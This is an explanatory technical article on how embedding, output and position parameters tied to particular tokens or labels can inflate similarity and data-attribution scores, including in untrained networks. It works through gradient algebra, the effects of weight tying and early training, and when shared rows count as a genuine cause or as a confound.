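# Shared-Input Parameters as a Confound in Data Similarity and Data Attribution

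## What do these methods measure, and which parameters belong to particular inputs?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers often want to know which inputs a trained network treats as related, either to find the training examples behind a particular behaviour (data attribution) or to map how the network organises its inputs (data similarity). Several methods used for both purposes give each pair of inputs a score. But some parameters are used only for particular words or labels, and two inputs that share them can score as related even in a network that has learned nothing.

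Take two invented sentences: "He never cooks because he is lazy" and "We spent a lazy afternoon by the river". They have one word in common, which is an accusation in the kitchen and a pleasure by the river. Suppose a researcher trains a network to flag insulting comments, runs one of these methods on the pair, and gets a high similarity score. Perhaps training taught the network to link "lazy" with insults, and it now responds to both sentences in that light. There is a duller possibility. The network stores a list of numbers for the word "lazy", both sentences use that list, and the score reflects the shared list. A network that nobody has trained has such a list too, filled with random values. The score alone does not show which explanation is right. (The example adapts one from Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, whose real sentences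 share several other words as well.)

### From a sentence to a gradient

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, written together as one long vector $w$. They start at random values, which is called random initialisation, and training then changes them in many small steps.

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an ID that selects one row of a matrix called the embedding table. This embedding row is a vector, typically of several hundred or several thousand parameters, that represents the token in all of the network's later computation. The lookup depends only on the symbol, so "laziness" may have its own row even though it is close in meaning to "lazy", and "bank" has the same row whether it refers to a river bank or a savings bank.

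The layers that follow combine and transform these vectors until they produce a final vector $h$. The output layer holds one row of parameters, $u_c$, for each possible answer $c$: a class such as "insulting", or a candidate next token. The inner product $u_c \cdot h$ is the score of that answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot h)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k \cdot h)}$$

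A per-example loss $\ell(z; w)$ measures how badly the network does on one example $z$, which consists of an input and its correct label $y$. The usual choice is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to $y$. This loss is zero when $p_y = 1$ and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls toward zero.

The gradient of the loss, $\nabla \ell(z; w)$, has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss. If a parameter isn't used to compute an example's loss, its entry is exactly zero. The Hessian, $H$, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, one for every pair of parameters, and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around the current values.

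### Four ways of scoring a pair

**Gradient similarity** estimates how far a training step on one example would help or harm the network on another. In its plainest form it is an inner product:

$$\mathrm{GradSim}(z, z') = \nabla \ell(z; w) \cdot \nabla \ell(z'; w)$$

A training step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla \ell(z; w)$, which to a first approximation lowers the loss on $z'$ by $\eta$ times the inner product above. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) turned this into a method called TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Its practical version adds up the inner products over checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, and weights each by the step size in use at the time. Using only a few selected checkpoints saves computation but may give a less accurate estimate (*Understanding AI from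 the Inside*, 2026). Many researchers also divide the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives a cosine between −1 and 1.

**Influence functions** estimate how the loss on one example would change if another had counted slightly more in training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them from robust statistics to modern machine learning:

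$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\nabla \ell(z'; w)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z; w)$$

A plain inner product gives every direction in parameter space the same weight. Including the inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, because moving the parameters that way barely changes the loss on the other training examples, and less weight to steep directions. Removing an example corresponds to adding $-1/n$ to its weight, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so the same formula approximates the effect of deleting an example and retraining. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the Hessian has an inverse, but the Hessian of a deep network generally has none. The common remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix and invert $H + \gamma I$ instead (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Bayesian Influence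 Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*).

The signs are easy to confuse because the two conventions are opposite. In Koh and Liang's formula, a negative value means that extra weight on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$, so $z$ helps, whereas Garima and colleagues give helpful examples positive scores.

**Covariances of losses** measure whether two examples are sensitive to the same changes in the parameters. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define the score as

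$$K(z, z') = \mathrm{Cov}_{w}\left[\ell(z; w),\, \ell(z'; w)\right]$$

where $w$ now varies at random around the trained parameters. In practice a sampling program perturbs the trained network many times, records every example's loss under each perturbation, and computes how the losses vary together. It favours parameter values that are close to the trained ones and keep the training loss low. If the losses of two examples tend to rise and fall together, their covariance is positive, and Adam and colleagues take this as evidence that the network processes them in related ways. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation.

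This covariance is closely related to an influence function. Kreer and colleagues approximate the random perturbations by a Gaussian distribution and expand the losses around the trained parameters. The leading term of the covariance is then $\nabla \ell(z'; w)^{\top} (H + \gamma I)^{-1} \nabla \ell(z; w)$, which is the influence function with the usual damping term $\gamma I$ and without the minus sign. So three of the families use, at least to a first approximation, the same expression, which is two gradients with a matrix between them. For plain gradient similarity that matrix is the identity. The Gaussian approximation does not strictly hold for deep networks, so the correspondence is only a guide to what affects the scores.

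**Representation similarity** dispenses with losses and gradients. It compares activations, the numbers that a chosen layer produces for each input, in order to describe how that layer arranges the inputs. If $a(x)$ is the vector of activations for input $x$, the simplest score for a pair is $K_{ij} = a(x_i) \cdot a(x_j)$. Computing it for all pairs gives a matrix, and researchers can compare two whole networks by comparing their matrices on the same inputs. A standard measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019):

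$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\langle K_c, L_c \rangle}{\lVert K_c \rVert \, \lVert L_c \rVert}$$

$K$ and $L$ are the two networks' matrices, the subscript marks centring (subtracting the row and column means), and the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. One question behind CKA was whether networks with the same architecture, trained from different random initialisations, learn similar representations. Representational similarity analysis, an older, related method, computes the distances between activations in each network and correlates the two sets of distances.

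Researchers developed TracIn and influence functions to trace the effects of training, and they use loss covariances and representation similarity mainly to map how a model organises its inputs. Adam and colleagues call these two aims "provenance" and "functional coupling". The division is loose. Kreer and colleagues use the negative of a loss covariance for attribution, and *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2019) uses gradients to find inputs that a network can hardly tell apart. It takes gradients of the network's output instead of its loss, because the loss also depends on the training criterion and, where labels are noisy, on the noise. The aim still affects how to interpret a score, because a shared parameter that distorts a map of the inputs may be part of the correct answer to a question about training.

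### Parameters that belong to particular inputs or labels

A shared-input parameter is one tied to a particular input symbol or label, and so shared by the examples that contain that symbol or label. The main kinds are these:

| Parameter | What it belongs to | Which examples share it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding row | One token | Texts that contain the token |
| Output row | One class or next token | Examples with that label |
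| Position embedding | One place in the sequence | Texts long enough to reach that place |
| User or item vector | One user or item in a recommender system | Ratings by that user, or of that item |
| Task-specific head | One task in a network trained on several | All examples of that task |

Embedding rows are the clearest example of parameters that belong to particular inputs. A sentence without the word "invoice" doesn't use that word's row, so the row's entries in the sentence's gradient are all zero. Yeh and colleagues rely on this sparsity to make their calculations feasible. By their figures, the embedding table of BERT-base, a widely used language model, holds 23 million of its 110 million parameters. According to *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), the embedding and output matrices of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, grow with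 vocabulary size times network width, while the inner layers grow with the number of layers times the width squared. Parameters tied to particular words therefore take up the largest share in small models with large vocabularies.

Output rows are less specific to particular examples, because the softmax divides by a sum over all the answers and so gives every example some gradient on every row. For the correct answer that gradient is $(p_y - 1)h$, and for any other answer $c$ it is $p_c h$. The label still singles out one row. For example, if a network with a thousand classes gives each of them equal probability, the correct row's gradient is 999 times as large as any other row's and points in the opposite direction.

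Some language models use weight tying, in which a single matrix serves as both the embedding table and the output layer. *Probability Signature* (2025) gives Qwen2.5-3B-base as an example. Weight tying makes it harder to assign embedding rows to particular inputs. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) notes that in an untied model, most rows receive gradient only when their token appears in the current training batch. In a tied model, every row also receives gradient through the softmax at every step.

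Each position embedding corresponds to a position in the text. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives pseudocode for a GPT-style model that adds a vector for each token to a vector for its position. The first token of every text therefore uses the same position vector, while only texts with at least 900 tokens use the 900th. The two "lazy" sentences share seven position vectors in such a model, although "lazy" is the seventh word in one and the fourth in the other.

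Recommender systems are the most extreme case of parameters belonging to particular inputs. A common design stores one vector per user and one per film, and predicts a rating from their inner product, so every parameter except a few general offsets belongs to a particular user or film. Task-specific heads belong to broader groups of inputs. A network that both translates and summarises may have a separate output layer for each task, with all the translation examples sharing one layer.

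Most of the remaining parameters are used for every input. In a transformer, these are the attention weights, which combine information from different positions, the weights of the feed-forward layers, and the scaling factors that keep activations in range. Individual entries of their gradients can still be zero, for instance where an input leaves a unit inactive, but that depends on what the network computes from the input, not on which symbols the input contains. An image classifier built from convolutions, which are small filters that slide over the whole picture, has no embedding table, so the only parameters that belong to particular inputs are in its output layer.

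Every input also uses the inner layers' biases, the constants that each layer adds to its results. The output layer has a separate bias for each class, so its biases belong with the output rows.

Many language models attach special start and end tokens to every text. Because these tokens are always present, their presence cannot distinguish one pair of inputs from another, even though each has a row in the embedding table and so looks like a tied parameter. The same is nearly true of "the". Tokens can be placed on a scale by how many texts contain them, with "lazy" towards the rare end and the start token at the other extreme.

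### When overlap becomes a confound

In statistics, a confounder is a common cause of two quantities that makes them appear connected. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in this sense. When two networks are compared, similarities among the raw inputs affect both networks' similarity matrices, so the matrices can agree even if the networks do quite different things.

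Shared-input parameters create a similar problem for pairs of inputs. Researchers usually want to measure learned similarity, which exists because of training and is absent from the same architecture with untrained weights. Overlap in symbols or labels affects the score directly, through the tied row. It also tends to accompany learned similarity, because comments that contain the same unusual word are often about the same kind of thing, and training often leads a network to handle them alike. High scores and learned similarity will therefore occur together across a large collection of pairs, which makes it easy to treat the score as a measure of learned similarity. Overlap is a confound when someone mistakes its effect on the score for learned similarity. Adam and colleagues warn that correlations between examples with the same label are often spurious, because random changes to the output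 rows move the losses of all those examples together.

Whether the score is misleading depends on how it is interpreted. If the river sentence was in the training data, it probably changed the row for "lazy", which the kitchen sentence also uses. That matters to a researcher tracing the effects of training, but the score alone does not show that the network represents anything in common between a man who will not cook and an afternoon by the water.

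## How can inputs look related before any training?

Every example has a gradient even in an untrained network, because the loss depends on the network's random parameters. A researcher can therefore compute gradient similarity before any training. Part of that similarity comes from which parameters the two examples use rather than from noise, and simple algebra is enough to find that part.

### Shared tokens

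An example $z$ has token $t_i$ at position $i$, and each token $v$ has an embedding row $e_v$. The network's input vector at position $i$ is $e_{t_i}$, plus a position vector in some models. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works backwards from the loss and produces a vector $\delta_i$ for each position, called the backpropagated signal, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as the input vector at that position changes.

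A small change to row $e_v$ moves the vector at every position where $v$ occurs, and moves nothing else. By the chain rule, the row's gradient is the sum of the signals at those positions:

$$\nabla_{e_v}\ell(z) = \sum_{i:\,t_i=v}\delta_i$$

Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, derives the same thing in matrix form and shows that learned position embeddings obey the same rule, with places in the sequence instead of tokens. Multiplying the gradients of two examples row by row and adding up gives the embedding table's whole contribution to their inner product:

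$$\sum_{v}\nabla_{e_v}\ell(z)\cdot\nabla_{e_v}\ell(z') = \sum_{i,j}\mathbf{1}[t_i=t'_j]\;\,\delta_i\cdot\delta'_j$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ, so only shared tokens contribute. This is the direct path, in which two inputs look similar because they use, and would update, the same tied row.

Take the two "lazy" sentences again, with embedding vectors of just two numbers and some invented signals.

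| Row | Gradient, kitchen sentence | Gradient, river sentence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooks | (5, −3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| lazy | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| river | (0, 0) | (4, 2) | 0 |

The kitchen sentence has its largest gradient on "cooks", but this doesn't affect the inner product because the river sentence's gradient there is zero. Only "lazy" contributes, adding $2 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 1$. If the river sentence read "a lazy, lazy afternoon", and the signal at the extra "lazy" were (1, 2), its gradient for the "lazy" row would be the sum of the signals at both occurrences, (2, 1), and the contribution would rise to 5.

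Overlap makes a non-zero term possible, but the term's sign and size depend on the signals, which in turn depend on everything above the embedding table, including the label. Suppose the network has two classes and gives each a probability of one half. Swapping the river sentence's label then exactly negates each of its signals, so (1, −1) becomes (−1, 1) and the contribution becomes −1. A shared word can therefore lower a score as easily as raise it. Yeh and colleagues found the same dependence in a model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. For pairs of examples that share the word "not", the contribution of its row was 0.34 where both used it to negate a verb and had the same label, −0.12 where the labels differed, and −0.05 where one example used it in the phrase "not only".

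The zeros in the embedding gradients do not depend on training. Privacy researchers encountered them in systems where several parties train a model together by exchanging gradients instead of data. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) notes that the embedding gradients expose which words a participant's texts contain, though not their order.

Whether two uses of a word select the same row depends on the architecture. According to *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models* (2023), recommender systems generally keep a separate table for each categorical feature, whereas all the words of a document share one table. If a user and a film both come from France, the two uses of "France" would normally select rows in different tables, so they would not overlap.

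### Shared labels

At the other end of the network, recall that an output row's gradient is $p_c h$ for a wrong answer and $(p_y - 1)h$ for the right one. Write $r$ for the vector of these coefficients, called the residual: the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Adding up the products over all the rows gives

$$\sum_c (r_c h)\cdot(r'_c h') = (r\cdot r')\,(h\cdot h')$$

So the output layer's contribution is a product of two similarities, one between the residuals and one between the final activations.

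An untrained classifier usually has scores close to zero, which makes its predictions close to uniform. With $K$ classes and $p_c = 1/K$ throughout, two examples with the same label have

$$r\cdot r' = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2 + (K-1)\,\tfrac{1}{K^2} = 1-\tfrac{1}{K}$$

and two examples with different labels have

$$r\cdot r' = -2\cdot\tfrac{1}{K}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right) + (K-2)\,\tfrac{1}{K^2} = -\tfrac{1}{K}$$

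With two classes, these values are 0.5 for a pair that shares a label and −0.5 for a pair that doesn't, so a different label counts against a pair as much as a shared label counts for it. With many classes, a different label has almost no effect, so pairs that share a label stand out (for a thousand classes, the values are 0.999 and −0.001).

The activation factor $h \cdot h'$ could reverse the sign if it were negative. It is never negative when the last hidden layer uses a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, because two vectors without negative entries can't have a negative inner product. In such a network, the sign of the output layer's contribution shows whether the labels match.

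Labels can therefore be recovered from an untrained network's gradients. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) recovers the label of a single example by finding the one output row whose gradient points the opposite way from all the others. On a small image classifier with random weights, this rule found the right label in all 1,000 runs, using datasets of 10, 100 and 5,749 classes. An earlier method, which searches for an input and label that reproduce the gradient, was right between 79% and 90% of the time. The rule needs each example's gradient separately, so it fails if only a batch average is available.

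Computing the loss requires the correct label, so the gradient already depends on that label. Zhao and colleagues recovered the label from the gradient, which doesn't mean that the random network recognised the images. The same output rows contribute to covariances of losses, so those covariances can also reflect labels in an untrained image model.

Training does not remove the label effect. Dividing a residual by $1 - p_y$ makes the entry for the right answer −1 and the other entries non-negative with a sum of 1. For two examples with the same label, the inner product of these rescaled vectors is at least 1, and neither squared length exceeds 2, so their cosine is at least ½. For examples with different labels, a positive term can come only from a third answer to which the network gives some probability on both examples, and the cosine is at most ½. Both bounds hold for any parameters, random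 or trained. A well-trained network has tiny residuals, which make the raw inner product small, but the cosine does not depend on their size.

In a language model, the label at each position is the next token. As Boué describes, the targets are the input text shifted by one place, so every token except the first is both an input and a target. The word "lazy" therefore counts twice, through its embedding row and through its output row. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uniform predictions, the residual product is 0.99998 for each pair of positions with the same next token and −0.00002 for every other pair. Common words dominate the total. If "the" is the target at 50 positions in each of two texts, it alone supplies 2,500 matching pairs.

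### Layers that every input uses

Inputs can still look related when the embedding and output rows are left out of the calculation. The tied rows also supply the vectors that the rest of the network works on, and identical vectors make inputs look more similar there too.

Consider a layer that multiplies its incoming activation $a$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ now denote the backpropagated signal at the layer's output. The gradient of $W$ is the outer product $\delta a^{\top}$, a matrix in which each entry is one element of $\delta$ times one element of $a$. For two examples the inner product of these matrices splits into two factors:

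$$\langle \delta a^{\top},\, \delta' a'^{\top}\rangle = (\delta\cdot\delta')\,(a\cdot a')$$

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, describe how this identity saves memory, since a program can compute the two small products and never has to store either gradient. For sequences, *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) extends it to a sum over all pairs of positions:

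$$\sum_{i,j}(\delta_i\cdot\delta'_j)\,(a_i\cdot a'_j)$$

This formula is the same as the one for the embedding table, except that $a_i \cdot a'_j$ replaces the bracket. An embedding table is an ordinary layer whose input is a vector of zeros with a single 1 at the token's ID. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.

The next layer up receives embedding vectors. In an untrained network, two occurrences of the same token have the same random vector, so their cosine is 1. Different tokens have independent random vectors, and for vectors of 768 numbers, a common width in small language models, their cosine is typically within a few hundredths of zero. All tokens share the layer's weights, yet the gradients of those weights match up token by token almost as sharply as those of the embedding table's rows. This is the indirect path, where similarity arises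 because the same or similar vectors enter layers that all inputs use.

Position vectors make the test even harder to interpret. If a model adds a position vector to each token vector and the two have about the same length, the cosine similarity is about ½ both for the same token at two different positions and for two different tokens at the same position. The "lazy" sentences share seven positions and one word, so much of their similarity in an untrained model of this kind comes only from both having a first word, a second word and so on.

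Similarity on the indirect path can also be exact. In a GPT-style model, each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so two texts that open with the same copyright notice have identical activations throughout the notice in every layer, even before training. Where the texts diverge, deeper layers mix vectors from different positions. If attention scores start near zero, each position roughly averages everything before it, so one shared word makes many later positions slightly more alike.

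Charpiat and colleagues write the similarity of two inputs as a sum of activation products, each weighted by how strongly the outputs depend on that activation. They show that when a convolutional network uses one weight at many places, the contributions from all those places are added up before being multiplied across examples. Two images can therefore match without having similar activations at corresponding points, as long as their weighted averages agree. Similarly, a shared matrix in a text model accumulates one gradient over all positions, which loses much of the information about word order.

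### A network small enough to solve

A very simple classifier shows both paths at once. It averages the embedding vectors of a text's tokens to get $h$, and scores each class by $u_c \cdot h$. There are no other layers. Let $O$ be the proportion of position pairs, one from each text, that hold the same token. For random weights and near-uniform predictions, averaging over the possible starting values gives

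$$\mathrm{GradSim}(z,z') \approx (r\cdot r')\; O\;\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert e\rVert^2\right)$$

where $\lVert u\rVert$ and $\lVert e\rVert$ are the typical lengths of an output row and an embedding row. The $\lVert u\rVert^2$ term comes from the embedding table and the $\lVert e\rVert^2$ term from the output layer. Before training, then, gradient similarity in this network is label agreement multiplied by word overlap.

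If each word is one token, the kitchen sentence has seven tokens and the river sentence has eight. Most tokenisers give "He" and "he" separate rows, so only one of the 56 token pairs matches and $O = 1/56$. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients gives a cosine of $1/\sqrt{56}$, or about 0.13, if the sentences have the same label, and −0.13 if one is insulting and the other harmless. Leaving out the embedding table changes the expected cosine very little, because the output layer's term contains the same two factors.

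Unrelated texts look much more similar when they are longer. Suppose two words drawn at random from English text match one time in a hundred. The expected cosine is then roughly 0.09 for two unrelated ten-word sentences with the same label, and about 0.9 for two unrelated thousand-word articles with the same label. Nearly all of the 0.9 comes from words like "the" and "of". Real networks have more layers and won't reproduce these numbers, but there is no reason to expect an untrained network to give zero for unrelated texts, or to give the same baseline for short and long ones.

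### Tied embeddings

The row-by-row picture so far assumes separate matrices for input and output. Weight tying merges them, and Lagzian, Halvachi and colleagues (2026), in *AF-Muon*, a paper on training methods, set out what happens to the gradient. It becomes a sum of two parts:

$$G = \underbrace{\sum_i \mathbf{e}_{t_i}\,\delta_i^{\top}}_{\text{lookup}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j r_j\,h_j^{\top}}_{\text{softmax}}$$

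Here $\mathbf{e}_{t_i}$ is the vector with a single 1 at token $t_i$'s ID. The lookup part is as sparse as before, but the softmax part is generally nonzero in every row.

The clean sparsity is gone, though in an untrained model with uniform predictions the loss is more formal than practical, because the row of the correct next token still receives by far the largest share. A more serious consequence appears when two examples' gradients are multiplied, because the lookup part of one example now meets the softmax part of the other:

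$$\sum_{i,j} r'_{j,\,t_i}\;\delta_i\cdot h'_j$$

The coefficient $r'_{j,t_i}$ is close to −1 if the first text's input token at $i$ is the second text's target token at $j$. This term appears only in tied models, where a word that is an input in one text can match the same word as a target in another. The product involves a backpropagated signal and an activation, which have no particular reason to align.

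Subtracting the average row from the gradient doesn't fix this, as Lagzian and colleagues show. The softmax part already sums to zero over the vocabulary, because the probabilities and the correct answer each sum to one. The subtraction therefore leaves the softmax part unchanged and alters only the lookup part.

Tying can also make an untrained model's predictions non-uniform. Many transformers have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so before training the final vector still contains much of the embedding of the token just read. With tying, that embedding is also the token's output row, and its inner product with itself is large and positive, so the model can start out favouring a repeat of the last token.

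Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, trained a tied version of OLMo-1B, an open language model, and recorded the input and output sides' gradients before they were combined. Over the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the gradient norm came from the output side. This is a single run, and the norms are for whole batches, so the figure does not apply directly to the score of a pair. It is consistent with their comparison of finished models, in which the tied matrix resembled an untied model's output matrix more than its input matrix (average cosines of 0.72 and 0.53 after a linear alignment). An embedding row in a tied model is therefore largely an output row, and a strong gradient on it is weak evidence that the word occurred in the input.

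Small models are the most exposed to this confound. Lopardo and colleagues list GPT-2, BERT and Gemma among the models that tie their input and output matrices, and note that Qwen3 ties them in versions up to 4 billion parameters but not in those with 8 billion or more. Large models are now more often untied, and token matrices also make up a smaller share of their parameters. In the untied Pythia family, the input and output matrices together hold 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter model and 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

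### How quickly training changes this

All of the similarity described so far exists at step zero. It depends on the examples' tokens, labels and positions, not on anything the network has learned from other data. Almost as soon as training begins, what the network learns from other data starts to affect the similarity too.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, work out what the first training steps write into a transformer's weights. Their model has attention layers but no feed-forward layers, and represents each token by its vector of zeros and a single 1. The simplest case starts with all weights at zero, so that predictions are exactly uniform. Each time token $i$ precedes token $j$ in the training text, the first step then raises the output matrix's entry for that pair and slightly lowers the rest of row $i$. These are the residuals from the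 $K$-class calculation, now added up over a whole corpus. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix is approximately $s\eta\bar{B}$, where

$$\bar{B}_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j\mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|}$$

$P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$, $P(j \mid i)$ is how often token $j$ directly follows token $i$, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. So the matrix is a table of bigram statistics. A similar result holds for small random starting weights.

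The main term in the attention layers' value matrices, which determine what information passes between positions, appears only at the second training step. It combines bigram statistics with counts of which words occur earlier in the same text. The main term in the weights that determine where attention goes appears at the third step.

The guarantee's conditions cover only five training steps for the three-layer model and 200-token texts that Im and colleagues used in their experiments, with a learning rate of 0.005. In practice, the match lasted far longer. They trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, and compared the learned weights with the formulas. At the small learning rate, the cosine similarity between the two never fell below 0.998 in 100 passes through the data. At a rate ten times higher, it was still at least 0.9 after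 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing among 3,000 words, to 5.35. In Pythia-1.4B, a conventional language model with an embedding table and feed-forward layers, similarities between tokens also agreed strongly with the predicted ones early in training, then diverged from them, first in the earlier layers.

Embedding rows change more slowly, and the theorem has no formula for them because its model has no embedding table. In an untied OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found that after 20,000 steps the average input row still had a cosine of 0.87 with its random starting value, against 0.56 for output rows. Rows for rare words change the slowest. *LLM Biases* (2026) derives that early in training, while attention is still spread out, a model learns about a token at a rate proportional to the token's frequency. *TIDE* (2026) bounds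 the total squared gradient that reaches the row of a word seen only once, relative to that of a very common word. It gives the gap as five orders of magnitude, although the constants it lists seem to give closer to three. Either way, a rare word's row can stay close to random long after the layers above it have learned a good deal, and two texts that share the word will still match through a vector with little learned meaning.

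Strictly, a network has learned nothing only at step zero. A checkpoint from a few hundred steps in is a poor substitute for an untrained network, even if its output is still gibberish. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) found that shuffling the weights within each layer of image classifiers after 500 steps reduced performance to no better than that of the original random weights, so the arrangement of the weights already mattered by then.

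At step zero, "lazy" and "idle" have unrelated random rows, so their closeness in meaning doesn't make a sentence containing "lazy" more similar to one containing "idle". Once the weights pick up bigram statistics, words that tend to follow the same words begin to have similar effects. Im and colleagues find that "they" groups with "she" and "he" for this reason in the TinyStories corpus. This similarity is learned, but it is very shallow, since a table of word counts would also contain it.

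## When is this similarity an error, and when is it a real effect?

Researchers use similarity scores to answer at least three different questions, and a shared embedding row affects each answer differently.

### Removal, mechanism and activations

The removal question is whether leaving out a particular training example would change a particular prediction. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the classical version as

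$$\mathrm{Inf}(z) = m(w^*(D)) - m(w^*(D \setminus z))$$

where $D$ is the training set, $w^*(D)$ is the parameters that training on it produces, and $m$ is any measurement of the network, such as its loss on a test example. Starting weights and the order of the data are usually random, so two runs on the same data give different networks, and comparing one run with the example to one run without it mixes the example's effect with luck. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare distributions of $m$ over many runs, for instance by taking the difference between the two averages.

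The mechanism question is whether the trained network processes two inputs using a common mechanism that it learned, such as one that detects insults. Adam and colleagues call this functional coupling. In their theory, if two tasks depend on entirely separate weights, their losses have zero covariance. But nonzero covariance does not establish that two tasks share a learned mechanism, because a shared row of random numbers is enough to make their losses vary together.

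Comparing activations tests only whether two inputs produce similar ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the training texts whose internal representations most resemble those of an output, but it explicitly does not claim that those texts influenced the model. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that an output can resemble a training text the model did not rely on.

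Methods suited to different questions often disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve ways of ranking training documents, using seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Gradient methods agreed moderately with one another, as did activation methods, but the two families agreed little with each other. Approximation error probably explains some of the disagreement, but not all. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used a classifier of clothing images simple enough for them to calculate influence accurately. They ranked training examples by the effect of one extra training step, and again by the effect of slightly increasing an example's weight and fully re-optimising the model. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated.

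Agreement between methods can also mislead. Schoenegger and Roth looked at individual cases where the method families agreed, and word overlap was one of the apparent reasons, along with prompt formatting and similar task structure. If a gradient method and an activation method both link the two "lazy" sentences, the shared word can raise both scores, so their agreement is not much better evidence of a learned mechanism than either score alone.

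### The shared row as a real cause

For the removal question, the shared row is part of the right answer. A training step on the river sentence moves the row for "lazy", which the kitchen sentence also uses, so the embedding table's term belongs in any forecast of how that step changes the kitchen sentence's loss. This is true even at step zero: the score of an untrained network correctly predicts the effect of its next small training step. (Deletion tests on text classifiers, covered in the next section, check such predictions by retraining.)

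Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, tested how much this route matters. They trained small language models on English and one other language. A tokeniser normally gives a string the same row in both languages, but they renumbered the second language's tokens so that chosen strings had separate rows, without changing how the text was split. They then taught each model, in English only, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in the other language. English accuracy hardly changed, but Spanish accuracy fell from 74.6% when the languages shared all their common tokens to 42.7% when they shared none. German accuracy fell from 69.4% to 35.0%, close to guessing among the task's three possible answers.

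The figures measure a total effect, because separating the rows changes all of pretraining, including what the upper layers learn. They do not isolate the direct effect for any one example, but they do show that much of what a model learns from one set of texts can carry over to another through shared rows.

### The argument for calling it a confound

The case is different for someone asking about learned mechanisms. The argument runs as follows:

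1. Two inputs that share a symbol can score as similar before any training, by the direct path and the indirect one.
2. An untrained network has no learned mechanisms, so its score cannot be evidence of one.
3. Training leaves this source of similarity in place, because both inputs still look up the same row.
4. The score is a single number and does not show how much of it came from that source.
5. A high score for two such inputs is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network learned to treat them alike.

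Premise 3 is weaker than it may look because training changes both the row's contents and the signals that reach it. The row's contribution therefore changes during training, so subtracting the untrained score would not isolate what the network learned. The argument shows that the score is ambiguous, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong.

The main objection is that a trained embedding row carries learned meaning, so a match on the row may be a match in learned content. There is good evidence for this. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, networks with random inner layers and trained embeddings could memorise facts and do arithmetic, so the token matrices can hold much of what a model has learned. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) measured what pretraining had put into transformers' inner layers. An advantage of 12 to 19 points on F1,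 a measure of accuracy, shrank to 3 or 4 points in its larger models once almost all the token embeddings could no longer adapt to the task. Much of what had looked like knowledge in the inner layers therefore came from adjusting the embedding rows.

But the direct path depends on whether the symbols are identical, whatever their rows contain. Even if training has made the rows for "lazy" and "idle" almost the same, a sentence with "lazy" and a sentence with "idle" get nothing from the embedding table's term. Two sentences with "lazy" can get a large contribution even if the row is random, so that term cannot be measuring the meaning stored in the row. The objection is stronger for the indirect path, where the vectors for "lazy" and "idle" enter the next layer and their learned closeness affects the similarity.

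A network also doesn't need its embedding rows to carry meaning. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, set each row to a compressed image of the token's characters and froze it during training. A model with 0.5 billion parameters had almost the same training loss curve as an ordinary model. When two texts share a word in such a model, the row they share is an image of the word's spelling, and any meaning comes from the layers above. Ordinary rows are learned, so this result shows only that texts can share a row without sharing learned content.

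The objection is right only that a shared word can bring the same learned content into two sentences. That content is about the word, and the network may or may not use it in the same way in both sentences. How much the objection helps depends on the word.

### A rare name, a stop word and a word with two senses

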